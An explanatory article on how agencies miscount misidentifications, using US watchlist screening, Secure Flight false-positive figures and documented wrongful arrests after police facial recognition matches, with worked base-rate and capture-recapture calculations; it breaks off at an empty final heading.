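# Why institutions fail to count the people they misidentify

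## What is a misidentification, and what does it take to count one?

In December 2004, an international flight bound for the United States diverted because a passenger appeared to match the No Fly list, the federal list of people airlines may not carry. After the plane landed, federal authorities found that the passenger was not the person on the list. The same thing happened on another flight in May 2005. Both cases appear in *Terrorist Watch List Screening* (2006), a study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

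A misidentification occurs when an institution treats one person as another, or as the subject of someone else's record. Police forces, border agencies, airlines and credit bureaus match enormous numbers of people to records, mostly by computer. Some of the matches are wrong, but few of these institutions know how many. GAO could not say how many people had been misidentified using the US terrorist watchlist because nobody had a total.

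### Misidentification and the errors it resembles

A mistaken listing can look like a misidentification at check-in, but the agency has the right person and the list is wrong. GAO includes in this category both people who never belonged on the watchlist and people who once did but no longer do. An agency can take a mistakenly listed person off the list. It cannot do that for a misidentified traveller, because the entry belongs to somebody else, so it can only record that the traveller is a different person, for instance on a "cleared list" that airlines consult.

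The Terrorist Screening Center, the FBI-run body that keeps the watchlist, has a redress process through which affected people can ask for a correction. In 2005 it completed 112 referrals from that process and removed 31 names. Front-line agencies handled thousands of redress queries, most of them from misidentified people. The 31 removals count only names listed by mistake, not people mistaken for someone on the list.

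A correct match can also be followed by a bad decision. Passengers on the US Selectee list should go through extra screening and then fly. If an airline agent correctly matches a passenger to that list and then refuses boarding, the refusal is an error but not a misidentification.

Real cases are often harder to classify. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) describes Christopher Gatlin, whom police arrested for an assault after facial recognition software proposed him as a possible match. The photo was grainy, the face was hooded and partly hidden, and the police had no corroborating evidence. Gatlin spent 17 months in jail. The software made a false match and the officers made a poor decision, but the case is still a misidentification because the police treated Gatlin as someone he was not.

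"False positive" is a narrower term for a match that a system reports between a person and a record that isn't theirs. It becomes a misidentification when somebody acts on it. GAO uses the word "misidentification" more loosely to include everyone an agency initially matched in error, even people a clerk cleared by glancing at a birth date.

### How matching works

Almost all matching uses scores. To match names, software compares a traveller's details with each record on a list, allows for misspellings and transcription errors, and ranks the possible matches for a person to review. The operator chooses a match threshold, the score above which the system reports a possible match. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2009) explains that in Secure Flight, the US programme for screening airline passengers, a threshold of 95 would give fewer matches than one of 85.

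Facial recognition software converts each photograph into a set of numbers. It is trained so that these numbers differ between people but change little with lighting or viewpoint. The similarity score measures how close two sets are. One-to-one matching compares two photographs, as when a border gate checks a live face against a passport, and returns yes or no. One-to-many matching compares a single photograph, the probe, with a whole gallery. British police run about 25,000 one-to-many searches each month against some 19 million custody images in the Police National Database, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). A trained operator reviews the candidates the software returns and passes any apparent match to an investigating officer, who must find other evidence before acting.

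One-to-many searches do not always use a threshold. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2019) calls a search with a threshold "identification" and a search without one "investigation". Without a threshold, the software returns the nearest faces in its gallery, so a search for someone who is not in the gallery returns only the wrong people.

### What the threshold trades away

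Raising a threshold reduces false positives and increases false negatives, the true matches that the system misses. In *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, measured this trade-off for the software behind the Police National Database. It ran 3,513 searches for people whose photograph was in a gallery of about 180,000 images and 3,914 for people whose photograph was not.

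| Match threshold | True matches found | True matches missed | Searches for absent people that gave a false match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 8.1% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 1.0% | 2.7% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 13.1% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 0.2% | 32.6% |

As the threshold falls, each additional true match comes with more false ones. Lowering it from 0.90 to 0.85 recovers more than five true matches in every hundred and adds almost no false matches. Lowering it from 0.80 to 0.70 recovers less than one and adds thirty false matches per hundred searches for absent people. The averages also hide large differences between groups. At 0.80, the false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects and 9.9% for Black women. The test photographs were mostly clear and well posed, which stills from shop cameras seldom are, so a police force cannot use this table to determine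 its own error rates.

Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police chiefs raised the threshold after a warning in September 2024 that the system was biased. The share of searches with a possible match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the decision the following month. The percentages don't show whether the forces were right, because some of the lost leads would have pointed to the culprit and others to innocent people. Telling them apart would require a record of how each lead ended.

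### Two illustrations with invented numbers

Suppose an agency screens 2 million travellers a day. (US domestic flights carried about 1.8 million a day in the year to January 2006, according to figures GAO cites.) Five of the travellers are on the list, and the system flags all five. It also wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the rest.

- False flags: 1,999,995 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 200 a day
- Share of flags that are right: 5 ÷ (5 + 200) ≈ 2.4%

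On the same day, the system correctly clears 99.99% of the people who are not on the list, and about 98% of its flags are wrong. True matches are so rare that even a tiny error rate produces far more false flags than true ones, which statisticians call the base-rate effect. A system with one-tenth the error rate would still flag 20 innocent travellers for every five true matches.

So how accurate a system appears depends greatly on which percentage an institution chooses to publish. The College of Policing, which issues guidance to British police, defines the false alert rate for live facial recognition cameras as a proportion of everyone who passes the camera, and expects it to be 0.1% or less in most settings. A camera that scans 50,000 people could raise 50 false alerts and stay within that limit. Whether most of its alerts were wrong would depend on how many wanted people walked past.

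Two hundred false flags a day amount to fewer than two hundred new victims a day, because some people are flagged more than once. People who share a name with someone on a list go on sharing it, and GAO found that the same travellers could be stopped repeatedly.

In the second illustration, police search one face against a gallery of 10 million photographs, and each comparison has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match.

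- Expected false candidates: 10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10

If the culprit's photograph is not in the gallery, all ten candidates are innocent of the crime. If it is, at best one candidate in eleven is the culprit. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* gives the chance that a search produces at least one false match as 1 − (1 − f)^N, where f is the chance of a false match per comparison and N is the size of the gallery. For a gallery this large, that chance exceeds 99.99%, even though the same error rate per comparison would make a passport gate very dependable.

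The formula does not apply to every algorithm. NIST notes that a significant minority do not search the gallery this way, and that some keep the false positive rate steady as the gallery grows. On good pictures, the best software also produces far fewer than one false match per million comparisons. The Federation of American Scientists cites a system that gave a false match in about one in 300 searches against a gallery of 1.6 million mugshots, with a mugshot as the probe.

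Still, gallery size matters for the British table above, because the police database holds roughly a hundred times as many images as the test gallery. If the police software follows the simple formula, the false positive rate at a threshold of 0.85 would rise from 0.2% of searches to roughly one in five. The true rate may well be lower, because errors cluster on certain faces, but the laboratory tested only the smaller gallery.

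### The five steps of a count

To learn how often it misidentifies people, an institution has to notice each error, record it, label it as a misidentification, pool it with the others, and divide the total by the number of searches, screenings or actions in which the error could have happened.

An institution has to notice a misidentification before it can count it. An error that nobody notices is left out of the count of errors and is also counted as a success. It took two years to clear Gatlin's name, and during that time a tally of suspects found by facial recognition could have included him as a success.

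Many errors are noticed and corrected without being recorded. Airlines and border officers resolved many false watchlist matches on the spot by comparing birth dates, and GAO found that they generally had no readily available statistics on how many. Errors corrected this quickly are probably the most common type. The cases that stay on file are the ones that were serious or hard to resolve, so they are a poor sample of the rest.

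Records are hard to use for counting misidentifications if they don't label the cause. Entries such as "released" or "complaint closed" give the outcome but not the reason for the stop or complaint. Travellers cannot always supply the reason, because screening staff are generally not supposed to tell them why they were picked out. A person who blames the watchlist may have been selected at random. Anyone who later wants to count misidentifications has to reread every file.

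If offices do not pool their cases, each may know of only one or two and take them for flukes, and nobody sees that the errors involve the same name, camera or type of face. Pooling can also fail without anyone noticing. According to police documents that Wilding and Boffey saw, British forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the Police National Database as of November 2025. The count would be zero whether no wrongful arrests had happened or no force had reported one.

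The forces' figures also cannot simply be added together, because thresholds for different algorithms are not directly comparable. For live cameras, London's Metropolitan Police uses a threshold of 0.64 and Essex Police a score of 55, according to Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition*.

Ten errors in a thousand searches call for a very different response from ten in 10 million, so errors need to be expressed as a rate. The numerator and denominator of that rate must cover the same events. Between December 2003 and January 2006, agencies referred tens of thousands of uncertain matches with the US watchlist to the Terrorist Screening Center, and about half turned out to be misidentifications. The FBI treated the exact number as sensitive and would say only that it was substantially below 100,000. US border officers handled 431 million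 crossings in fiscal year 2005 alone. Dividing the misidentifications by the crossings would give a reassuringly small but wrong rate, because the numerator omits every false match that front-line staff had already cleared and includes referrals that had nothing to do with the border.

### Known cases, rates and estimates

An institution that completes only some of these steps can still publish a number. The Federation of American Scientists put documented US wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors at "at least nine" as of March 2026. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* (2026) put the number at over a dozen. Both count only known cases, so each is a minimum and doesn't show how common such arrests are. The counts could differ because of new arrests, older ones that came to light late, or different rules about what to include.

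If its denominator is sound, an error rate shows how often a system misidentifies people and allows comparison between years or between systems. But total harm can rise even as the rate falls. If the software's error rate halves and police then run four times as many searches, the number of errors doubles.

The unseen total of misidentifications can be estimated by multiplying the volume of activity by an error rate from, for example, a laboratory test or an audit of randomly chosen decisions. Wilding and Boffey used this reasoning when they wrote that British police had run more than half a million searches between 2018 and 2024, so thousands of suspects could have been misidentified.

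The inference is reasonable, but the estimated number of false matches varies widely with the threshold used. If none of the people sought in half a million searches were in the database, the laboratory's test rates imply that about 1,000 searches would have returned a false match at a threshold of 0.85, 13,500 at 0.80, and 163,000 at 0.70. The Home Office and the police chiefs refused to tell the two reporters which threshold was in use. Knowing it would only allow an estimate of how many searches returned a wrong face among the candidates. It is unknown how many of those people the police went on to question.

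## How many people have been wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match?

The British government at least publishes how many facial recognition searches its police run, but the United States has no official count of searches, the arrests that follow them, or cases in which police arrested the wrong person. Reporters and campaigners have compiled lists from court papers and news stories, but the lists differ.

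### The competing counts

By June 2026, the known number of people wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match had reached fifteen, according to *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which has represented several of them. Nathan Freed Wessler, who works on surveillance at the ACLU, had counted at least seven in an earlier tally. The Washington Post counted at least eight in January 2025 in *Arrested by AI* (2025), and the Federation of American Scientists counted at least nine in March 2026. A month later, Yu and Wessler listed fourteen names for the ACLU.

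Much of the disagreement between counts comes from delays in reporting. The ACLU of Florida's *Dillon v City of Jacksonville Beach Complaint* (2026) gives the month of the arrest and the month of the first press report for twelve people. In half of these cases, the gap was more than nine months. For Kimberlee Williams, arrested in Oklahoma in 2021 on Maryland warrants, it was nearly five years. The press had reported eleven of the twelve cases by the end of March 2026, so "at least nine" was true but already out of date. Any count of arrests made in 2025 or 2026 will probably keep growing for years.

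The people who compile these counts also make mistakes. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* describes Robert Dillon as the fifteenth victim, but he was already on the ACLU's list in April. The new name in June was Jalil Richardson of North Carolina, who spent almost three months in jail over a car theft in Jacksonville, Florida.

Lists of wrongful arrests also differ on which cases to count. The Washington Post includes Jason Vernau, whom Miami police held for three days in July 2024 over a fraudulent $36,000 cheque. The software correctly recognised Vernau, but the bank had sent the police the wrong clip, which showed him cashing a genuine $1,500 cheque on the same day. The police misidentified him as the fraudster even though the match was right, and the ACLU leaves him out. The ACLU's list of fifteen also appears to leave out Willie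 Allen Lynch, who was arrested in Jacksonville in 2015 over $50 of crack cocaine after a low-confidence search. Lynch maintained that the match was false but could not get enough evidence before trial to challenge the software.

Another case, that of Alain Vizcay Osorio, became public in November 2026. Police in Florence, Kentucky, arrested him in 2024 on suspicion of cheque fraud, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he showed that he had not been at the bank. A federal judge has let his lawsuit proceed, as ID Tech reported in *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Adding Vernau and Osorio to the ACLU's fifteen gives at least seventeen publicly known cases.

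### Robert Williams, Detroit, 2020

In 2018 a surveillance camera filmed a man stealing watches from an expensive shop. Investigators ran a poor-quality still from the video through Michigan's facial recognition system, which returned hundreds of possible matches. A trained image examiner employed by the state reviewed them and picked Robert Williams's driving licence photo. In a 2023 deposition quoted by The Washington Post, the examiner recalled having "loved" Williams's facial hair growth pattern and the thickness of his lips and cheeks.

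Detroit police put Williams's photo in a lineup, and the witness chose it. They obtained a warrant, and in January 2020 officers handcuffed Williams in front of his daughters and held him for about thirty hours. TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026) reports that officers told him during questioning that the arrest was based solely on a facial recognition lineup. The case later collapsed, and Detroit paid $300,000 to settle his lawsuit.

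By the time of the arrest, an examiner and a witness had both accepted the software's match. Their agreement was weaker evidence than two independent identifications, because both were judging a face that the software had selected for its likeness to the thief.

### Angela Lipps, Tennessee and Fargo, 2025

In April and May 2025, a woman with stolen identities and fake documents took money from several banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo had a similar case and ran a photograph through facial recognition software. Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma Jailed* (2026) reports that their department uses Clearview AI. The software returned Angela Lipps as a possible match. She lived in Tennessee and says she had never been to North Dakota.

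The photograph came from a fake identity card, not a bank's camera. West Fargo police gave Lipps's name to Fargo police at Fargo's request, but charged nobody in their own case for lack of evidence. Fargo's police chief conceded in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026) that his detectives had wrongly assumed West Fargo had also searched the surveillance pictures. He also pointed out that the face on a fake card may not belong to the person using it. His account leaves open whose face was on this card, but if the fraudster had used a picture of Lipps, the software would have made a correct match and still led police to an innocent woman.

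A Fargo detective then compared the bank video with Lipps's social media pictures and driving licence, and Lipps became a suspect. She alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and did not fit the description of the woman in the video, and that he did not disclose that the match came from the card (Carmenaty, 2026, *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, detective over wrongful arrest*). Most of the dates below come from the police department's timeline, which Coen (2026) reproduces in *Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective*.

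| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 June 2025 | Fargo police send the case to prosecutors |
| 1 July | Prosecutors issue charges; a judge issues a warrant and authorises extradition |
| 14 July | A US Marshals task force arrests Lipps at gunpoint while she is babysitting |
| 30 October | Lipps arrives at the county jail in North Dakota |
| 5 December | Fargo police learn that Lipps is in custody |
| 12 December | Her lawyer tells prosecutors of evidence that may clear her |
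| 19 December | A detective and a prosecutor interview Lipps |
| 23 or 24 December | Lipps leaves jail |

By the department's account, it did not know for 144 days that the woman it had asked other agencies to arrest was in custody. She was released within three weeks of the department finding out. Bank records placing her in Tennessee at the time of the thefts had existed since the spring.

Lipps spent a little over five months in custody, which many reports round up to six, and lost her home, her car and her dog. The police chief admitted errors but defended the process, saying that a prosecutor and a judge had each reviewed the case for probable cause. Those reviews were a weaker safeguard if both people read a file built around the same match. Fargo denies all of Lipps's allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss her $10 million lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police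 ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### Why a second look can repeat the error

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a computer's answer more than the evidence warrants. The Washington Post cites a 2012 study by a neuroscientist at University College London, in which a computer gave fingerprint examiners a ranked list of possible matches. The examiners were more likely to declare a false match with prints near the top. An officer reviewing a facial recognition result is in a similar position, usually with less training. Even professional facial examiners err about 30% of the time in simulated tasks, according to the ACLU of Florida, which cites the figure as a party to a lawsuit.

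The software's scores make this worse because they measure only how similar two images are but sound like probabilities of guilt. Dillon's match scored 93%, and a deputy recorded Richardson as a match with "85 percent accuracy", according to WSOC-TV's *AI misidentification results in wrongful arrest; man seeks justice*. Florida's police system held more than 38.5 million images in 2022, and a search of that many images could return several strangers who all score above 90%.

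Human review is also least useful for the matches that most need it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the software is often better than people at comparing faces and that its mistakes fall on the hard cases.

Showing the photo to a witness seems like a good way to check the match, because the witness has seen the culprit and knows nothing about the software. Suppose police suspect an innocent man because of an anonymous tip, and they show a witness his photo with five photos of people who look roughly like him. He doesn't especially resemble the culprit, so a witness who guesses will choose him about one time in six, and a witness with a clear memory may reject all six photos.

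Now suppose that facial recognition software picked the innocent suspect out of a huge gallery because he looks like the culprit. The police chose the fillers because they look like him, so most of them look less like the culprit than he does. A witness who remembers nothing still has a one-in-six chance of choosing him, but a witness who remembers the culprit fairly well is now much more likely to do so, even though good memory normally protects an innocent suspect. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness error, told The Washington Post that police who build a lineup this way may in effect trick the witness.

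Yu and Wessler attribute at least seven wrongful arrests, including Dillon's, to lineups of this kind. Police in Jacksonville Beach were looking for a man who had tried to lure a child at a McDonald's, and a restaurant employee who had not seen the crime picked Dillon's photo. An employee had described the suspect as a regular, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away, and a search of number-plate readers had found no trace of his vehicles in the area. According to his ACLU of Florida lawyers, the officer left this out of the warrant application.

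Officers can also pressure witnesses. The victim in Christopher Gatlin's case had a brain injury and told police he remembered little. He put Gatlin's photo on the discard pile and pointed to another man. A detective kept prompting him, at one point suggesting that he imagine both men in a stocking cap, until the victim settled on Gatlin. A judge later watched the body-camera video and threw out the identification.

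### What police files show

All the lists start from people who managed to make their cases public. The Washington Post also used police files. Its reporters identified 75 departments that use facial recognition through contracts, press reports and public records requests. Forty of them shared records of cases in which it had led to arrests, but 17 of those gave too little detail to show whether officers had tried to corroborate the match. Fifteen of the other 23 departments, spread over 12 states, had arrested people without any independent evidence connecting them to the crime. Most of those arrests broke the department's own rules.

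In some files, officers wrote as if the software's result proved the suspect's identity. One officer described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match". In other files, an officer had compared the two faces and decided they were the same person, or a witness had picked the photo from a lineup.

Fifteen of the 23 departments, or 65%, made at least one arrest without corroborating evidence. The share of arrests that lacked such evidence may be different, because a department with one such arrest among hundreds counts the same as a department that never corroborated anything. The 23 are also not a random sample. Departments with something to hide may have refused to share files, while those that keep detailed files may be more careful than the rest. And they are a small fraction of the departments that use facial recognition. Clearview AI has told potential investors that 3,100 US police departments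 use its software, and 23 is less than 1% of that.

A suspect arrested without corroborating evidence may still be guilty. The newspaper found four such arrests in Florence, Kentucky. One of the four people pleaded guilty to theft, and the other three cases were still open in January 2025. Osorio, arrested by the same department in 2024, may have been one of the three. The files therefore show that police often skip the step designed to catch false matches, but counting the false matches that got through would require following every such arrest to its outcome.

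### Estimating the cases on neither list

To estimate how many fish live in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, put them back and later catch a second batch. If half the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists of people. If the first list has *a* names, the second has *b*, and *m* names appear on both, the estimated total is *a* × *b* ÷ *m*.

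The two lists to compare are The Washington Post's and Yu and Wessler's, both cut off at the end of 2024 so that each could have included every arrest. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 896* names seven of the eight people on the newspaper's list. The eighth is almost certainly Michael Oliver, whose arrest had been in the news since 2020.

| Person arrested | Police who sought or made the arrest | Date | The Washington Post | Yu and Wessler |
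|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nijeer Parks | Woodbridge, New Jersey | February 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Michael Oliver | Detroit | July 2019 | Yes | Yes |
| Robert Williams | Detroit | January 2020 | Yes | Yes |
| Kimberlee Williams | Maryland counties | June 2021 | No | Yes |
| Christopher Gatlin | St Louis | August 2021 | Yes | Yes |
| Alonzo Sawyer | Maryland transit police | March 2022 | Yes | Yes |
| Randal Quran Reid | Jefferson Parish, Louisiana | November 2022 | Yes | Yes |
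| Porcha Woodruff | Detroit | February 2023 | Yes | Yes |
| Jason Killinger | Reno, Nevada | September 2023 | No | Yes |
| Jason Vernau | Miami | July 2024 | Yes | No |
| Robert Dillon | Jacksonville Beach, Florida | August 2024 | No | Yes |
| Javier Lorenzano-Nunez | Phoenix | October 2024 | No | Yes |
| Alain Vizcay Osorio | Florence, Kentucky | 2024 | No | No |

The first list has eight names, the second has eleven, and they share seven.

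- Estimated total: 8 × 11 ÷ 7 ≈ 12.6

Together the two lists contain twelve people, so the formula implies that they missed at most one. Both missed Osorio, who brings the known cases to thirteen, already more than the estimate. If Vernau is left out because the software was right about him, the lists have seven and eleven names and share seven, so the estimated total is exactly eleven. That would make the ACLU's list complete, but it omits Osorio.

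The method assumes that the lists are independent, so that being on one makes a person no more likely to be on the other. But these two lists draw on the same lawsuits and press reports. Gatlin's case became public the same month the newspaper published its investigation, and anyone compiling a list later would have found him there. Shared sources inflate the overlap between the lists, which makes the estimated total too low.

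The method also assumes that everybody has a reasonable chance of being listed. All eight of the newspaper's cases ended in dismissal. A person who pleaded guilty to a crime someone else committed, or who never learned that software was involved, has almost no chance of appearing on either list. If there had been 1,000 wrongful arrests and only 13 had reached a court filing or a newspaper, this method would still give an estimate near 13. The 12.6 figure is best read as an estimate of how many cases had become public, and it is slightly low even for that.

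A useful second list would have to be compiled without relying on publicity, for example by following a random sample of police searches through to their outcomes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such an audit found ten wrongful arrests from before 2025, one of which was already among the thirteen public names. The public names would then be about a tenth of the total, which would be about 130. With only one match, the true figure could be several times higher or lower, but the estimate would include arrests that were never publicized.

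### The case for the police

The seventeen known cases since 2019 are few compared with the number of searches. Florida's system alone handles more than 8,000 searches a month, or about 96,000 a year, and the ACLU attributes two known wrongful arrests to it. A defender of the technology could assume that Florida's true total is fifty times as high and still calculate roughly one wrongful arrest per thousand searches.

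Many searches lead to no arrest, however, so arrests are the better denominator. New York City's police made 2,878 arrests from facial recognition in their first five years of using it, according to the Federation of American Scientists. If 1% of those arrests were of the wrong person, that would be about 29 people in one city, more than all the publicly known cases nationwide. So the short national list is compatible with an error rate of 1%, and with much lower or higher rates. A lack of known errors is little evidence of a low rate unless someone has followed up the arrests. If someone had followed up all 2,878 and found no wrong person among them, statisticians could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one in 950.

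The Federation of American Scientists reports that facial recognition software makes an error about once in 1,000 attempts in NIST's laboratory evaluations, depending on conditions, and that error rates have roughly halved every two years in some tests. But those results come from good photographs of people who cooperate. Accuracy on surveillance images is much lower and harder to measure, and no independent body has tested the software as police use it, with poor images and an officer choosing from a list of candidates.

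The NIST rate is also hard to apply to the way police search. One error per 1,000 would imply about eight errors a month in Florida, but when a search returns a list of lookalikes, whether an innocent person goes to jail depends on what the officer does next. To measure a rate that applies to police searches, testers would need to run real surveillance stills of people whose identity they already know, have working officers choose from the results, and record how often the officers choose wrongly.

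The same gap affects the argument about race. Seven of the eight people on The Washington Post's list are Black, and federal tests in 2019 found that some software misidentified Black and Asian people up to 100 times as often as white men. According to Biometric Update, the top-ranked algorithms now show very small differences between groups in NIST's tests. Several recent victims, including Dillon and Lipps, are white. Better software, wider use, or reporters taking an interest in different cases may explain the change. Separating these explanations would require the number of searches and arrests for each group, which can't be found in the public lists.

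Police forces also argue that a match is only a lead. The sheriff's office that runs Florida's system said in ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) that its results "are never 'matches'" and that any officer who arrests someone on that basis is solely liable. Biometric Update's *Problem with police use of facial recognition isn’t with the biometrics* similarly attributes the mistakes to police and says the software is, if anything, too good at finding people who look alike.

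Jacksonville Beach had a written order from April 2022 that called facial recognition results "strictly investigative leads", but its officer still obtained the warrant for Dillon two years later. According to the ACLU of Florida, the order did not specify what evidence an officer needed before asking for a warrant. Lipps alleges that Fargo had no policy in 2025. The Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026) now treats the software as a way to develop leads. A department could check whether such rules work by going through its own files and counting the arrests after a match in which officers had independent evidence before the arrest. Files that reporters obtained from 23 departments suggest that many would do badly on this measure.

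The strongest defense of facial recognition is that police arrested the wrong people long before they had it. Mistaken eyewitnesses contributed to 986 of the wrongful convictions that have ended in exoneration in the United States since 1989, more than a quarter of the total, according to National Registry of Exonerations figures cited by The Washington Post. Facial recognition may sometimes point police away from someone a witness has wrongly accused. It also helps solve cases when used with other evidence. After the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, federal investigators used it with phone location data and social media posts in an inquiry that led to more than 1,200 convictions.

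The 986 exonerations and the seventeen arrests can't be compared directly, because exonerations follow convictions and cover decades when police had no facial recognition software. The two kinds of error also overlap, since in many of the known cases the software produced a match and a witness then confirmed it. A fair test would compare arrests for similar crimes in the same department, measuring how often police later cleared people whose cases began with a facial recognition match and how often they cleared those whose cases began with a tip or a witness. Each file would have to record how the suspect's name first came up, but Gatlin's charging papers stated only that he "has been identified".

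## How many travellers has the United States mistaken for people on its terrorist watchlist?

Nobody knows the total, but the US government has measured a false positive rate for air travel, a figure that is missing for facial recognition arrests. In fiscal years 2012 and 2013, about two in every 100,000 airline passengers reached the airport wrongly matched to one of two terrorist lists. The rate does not cover land borders, traffic stops or the government's other lists.

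### Who is on the watchlist and who checks it

In early 2003 several federal agencies kept their own lists of suspected terrorists and had no consistent way of sharing them. A presidential directive that September created the Terrorist Screening Center (renamed the Threat Screening Center by the FBI in 2025) to merge the lists, and the centre announced the combined watchlist in March 2004. Intelligence agencies and federal law enforcement nominate people for the watchlist, and the centre accepts or rejects each nomination.

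The watchlist includes more than a million people, about 6,000 of them Americans, according to Just Security's *Oversight Board's Watchlist Report Underscores Need for Major Overhaul*. The figures come from a January 2025 report by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal body that reviews counterterrorism programmes. The effects of being listed depend on which part of the watchlist a person is in. GAO's *Terrorist Watchlist* (2025) describes five parts and how each affects US citizens and permanent residents.

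| Part of the watchlist | Who is on it | Possible consequences |
|---|---|---|
| No Fly List | People reasonably suspected of terrorist activity who also pose a threat of, for example, attacking an aircraft | May not board any flight to, from or over the United States |
| Selectee List | People who meet the reasonable suspicion standard and further, secret criteria | Extra screening at the airport, sometimes an air marshal on the flight |
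| Expanded Selectee List | People who meet the standard but not the criteria for the Selectee List | The same as for the Selectee List |
| Other known or suspected terrorists | People who meet the standard but not the criteria for the No Fly or Selectee lists | Permanent residents may be refused citizenship or entry |
| Watchlist exceptions | People who do not meet the standard but have links to those who do | Citizens may lose access to faster airport screening; permanent residents may face extra immigration checks |

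Many agencies check names against the watchlist. Consular officers check visa applicants, border officers check arrivals, and local police can check drivers during traffic stops. Agencies also check people who apply for passports or security clearances or try to buy guns. The terrorist alerts that credit bureaus attach to some people's files come from a separate Treasury list. Any watchlist check could misidentify someone, but most of the published figures come from airports and travellers' complaints.

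### What agencies could count in 2006

In 2006 GAO could count misidentifications only among the matches referred to the Terrorist Screening Center, about half of which were wrong. Before referral, front-line staff had cleared the obvious mismatches without keeping readily available statistics, and the agencies' own intelligence centres had tried to resolve the harder cases.

The share of referrals that were misidentifications, one half, is hard to interpret because it depends on how cautious front-line staff were. If border officers had cleared more easy cases before calling the centre, that share would have fallen, even if they had stopped just as many innocent travellers. Staff also referred clear matches so that the authorities could respond, which lowered the share.

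Even people who were cleared quickly sometimes had trouble. Border officers took potential matches aside for questioning and searches that could last several hours, and told GAO they preferred to err on the side of caution. Passengers whose names resembled one on the No Fly List usually could not check in online or at a kiosk, and had to queue at the ticket counter on every trip. Some people missed flights.

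GAO found no data on how often that happened, so it read samples of complaint letters, 24 to the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs airport security, and 28 to the border agency. Some people who wrote to the border agency said officers had questioned them at length and had not let them tell their families about the delay. These 52 letters describe the harm but cannot show how many other people experienced it.

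### How Secure Flight came to measure false positives

Airlines checked passengers on domestic flights against the watchlist themselves until 2009, when TSA began to take over the matching with Secure Flight. In an appropriations act for 2005, Congress had set ten conditions that the Secretary of Homeland Security had to certify were met before the system could go beyond testing. One was that errors in the underlying databases would not produce so many false positives that a significant number of passengers suffered or security staff wasted their time.

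Congress also told GAO to keep checking until the programme met all ten conditions. The department certified in September 2008 that it had met them all, but GAO found the following January that it had generally not achieved five. The condition on false positives was not among those five. By April 2009 TSA had achieved nine of the ten and had plans for completing the last, which concerned costs and schedules.

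TSA met that condition partly by collecting more information. From October 2008 its rules required airlines to ask passengers for their full name and date of birth. Most people who share a name do not share a date of birth, and a TSA test in 2004 had found that using birth dates would reduce false positives. Airlines also had to be able to accept a redress number, which the government gives to people who have applied for redress. A passenger who has been through the process and enters the number when booking should pass automatically. TSA then set a measure and a target for the false positive rate, and reported that the system met the target in trials alongside airlines in January 2009.

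Records sometimes contain the wrong birth date, so Secure Flight accepts dates within a certain range of the one on the watchlist. A wider range catches more listed people whose dates are slightly wrong, but it also flags more innocent passengers. In tests with an invented passenger list and watchlist, a contractor used a wider range than TSA's to decide which records matched, and found that Secure Flight missed some of those matches. TSA's intelligence officials decided that these misses were an acceptable risk and that widening the range would cause too many false positives.

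GAO's *Secure Flight* (2014) explains where in the process TSA counts an error. Software first compares each passenger with the lists, then removes people on the "cleared list" who have supplied a redress number. Analysts review the remaining possible matches by hand. Passengers whom the analysts cannot rule out may be unable to get a boarding pass until staff at the airport check their identity. The false positive rate is the percentage of all passengers found at the airport to have been wrongly matched to the No Fly or Selectee lists.

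| Measure | Minimum standard | Goal | Monthly results, fiscal 2012 | Monthly results, fiscal 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic passengers matched by the system | 0.125% | 0.1% or less | 0.08% to 0.12% | 0.07% to 0.09% |
| False positive rate | 0.06% | 0.03% | 0.0015% to 0.0023% | 0.0017% to 0.0026% |

The false positive rate was at most one-eleventh of the goal. That is a good result, but the goal was too loose to be a useful warning, because errors could have risen tenfold without exceeding it.

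A rough calculation turns the percentages into numbers of passengers. US domestic flights carried 658 million passengers in the year to January 2006. With that much traffic, the rates from 2012 and 2013 would give:

- At the lowest monthly rate: 658,000,000 × 0.0015% ≈ 9,900 false positives a year
- At the highest monthly rate: 658,000,000 × 0.0026% ≈ 17,100 false positives a year

The true figure could be higher, since Secure Flight also covers international flights. But the calculation counts journeys, so it includes some people more than once.

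According to the table, the system matched roughly one domestic passenger in 1,000, but only about one in 50,000 arrived at the airport with a false match to the two lists. The other matched passengers were really on a list, matched a list that the false positive rate doesn't cover, or were cleared beforehand. Leaving out people cleared beforehand makes sense for measuring harm to passengers, since those people may never notice that an analyst looked them up, but it is less helpful for judging the software. If the software got worse and the analysts worked harder to compensate, the rate would stay the same.

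### What the rate leaves out

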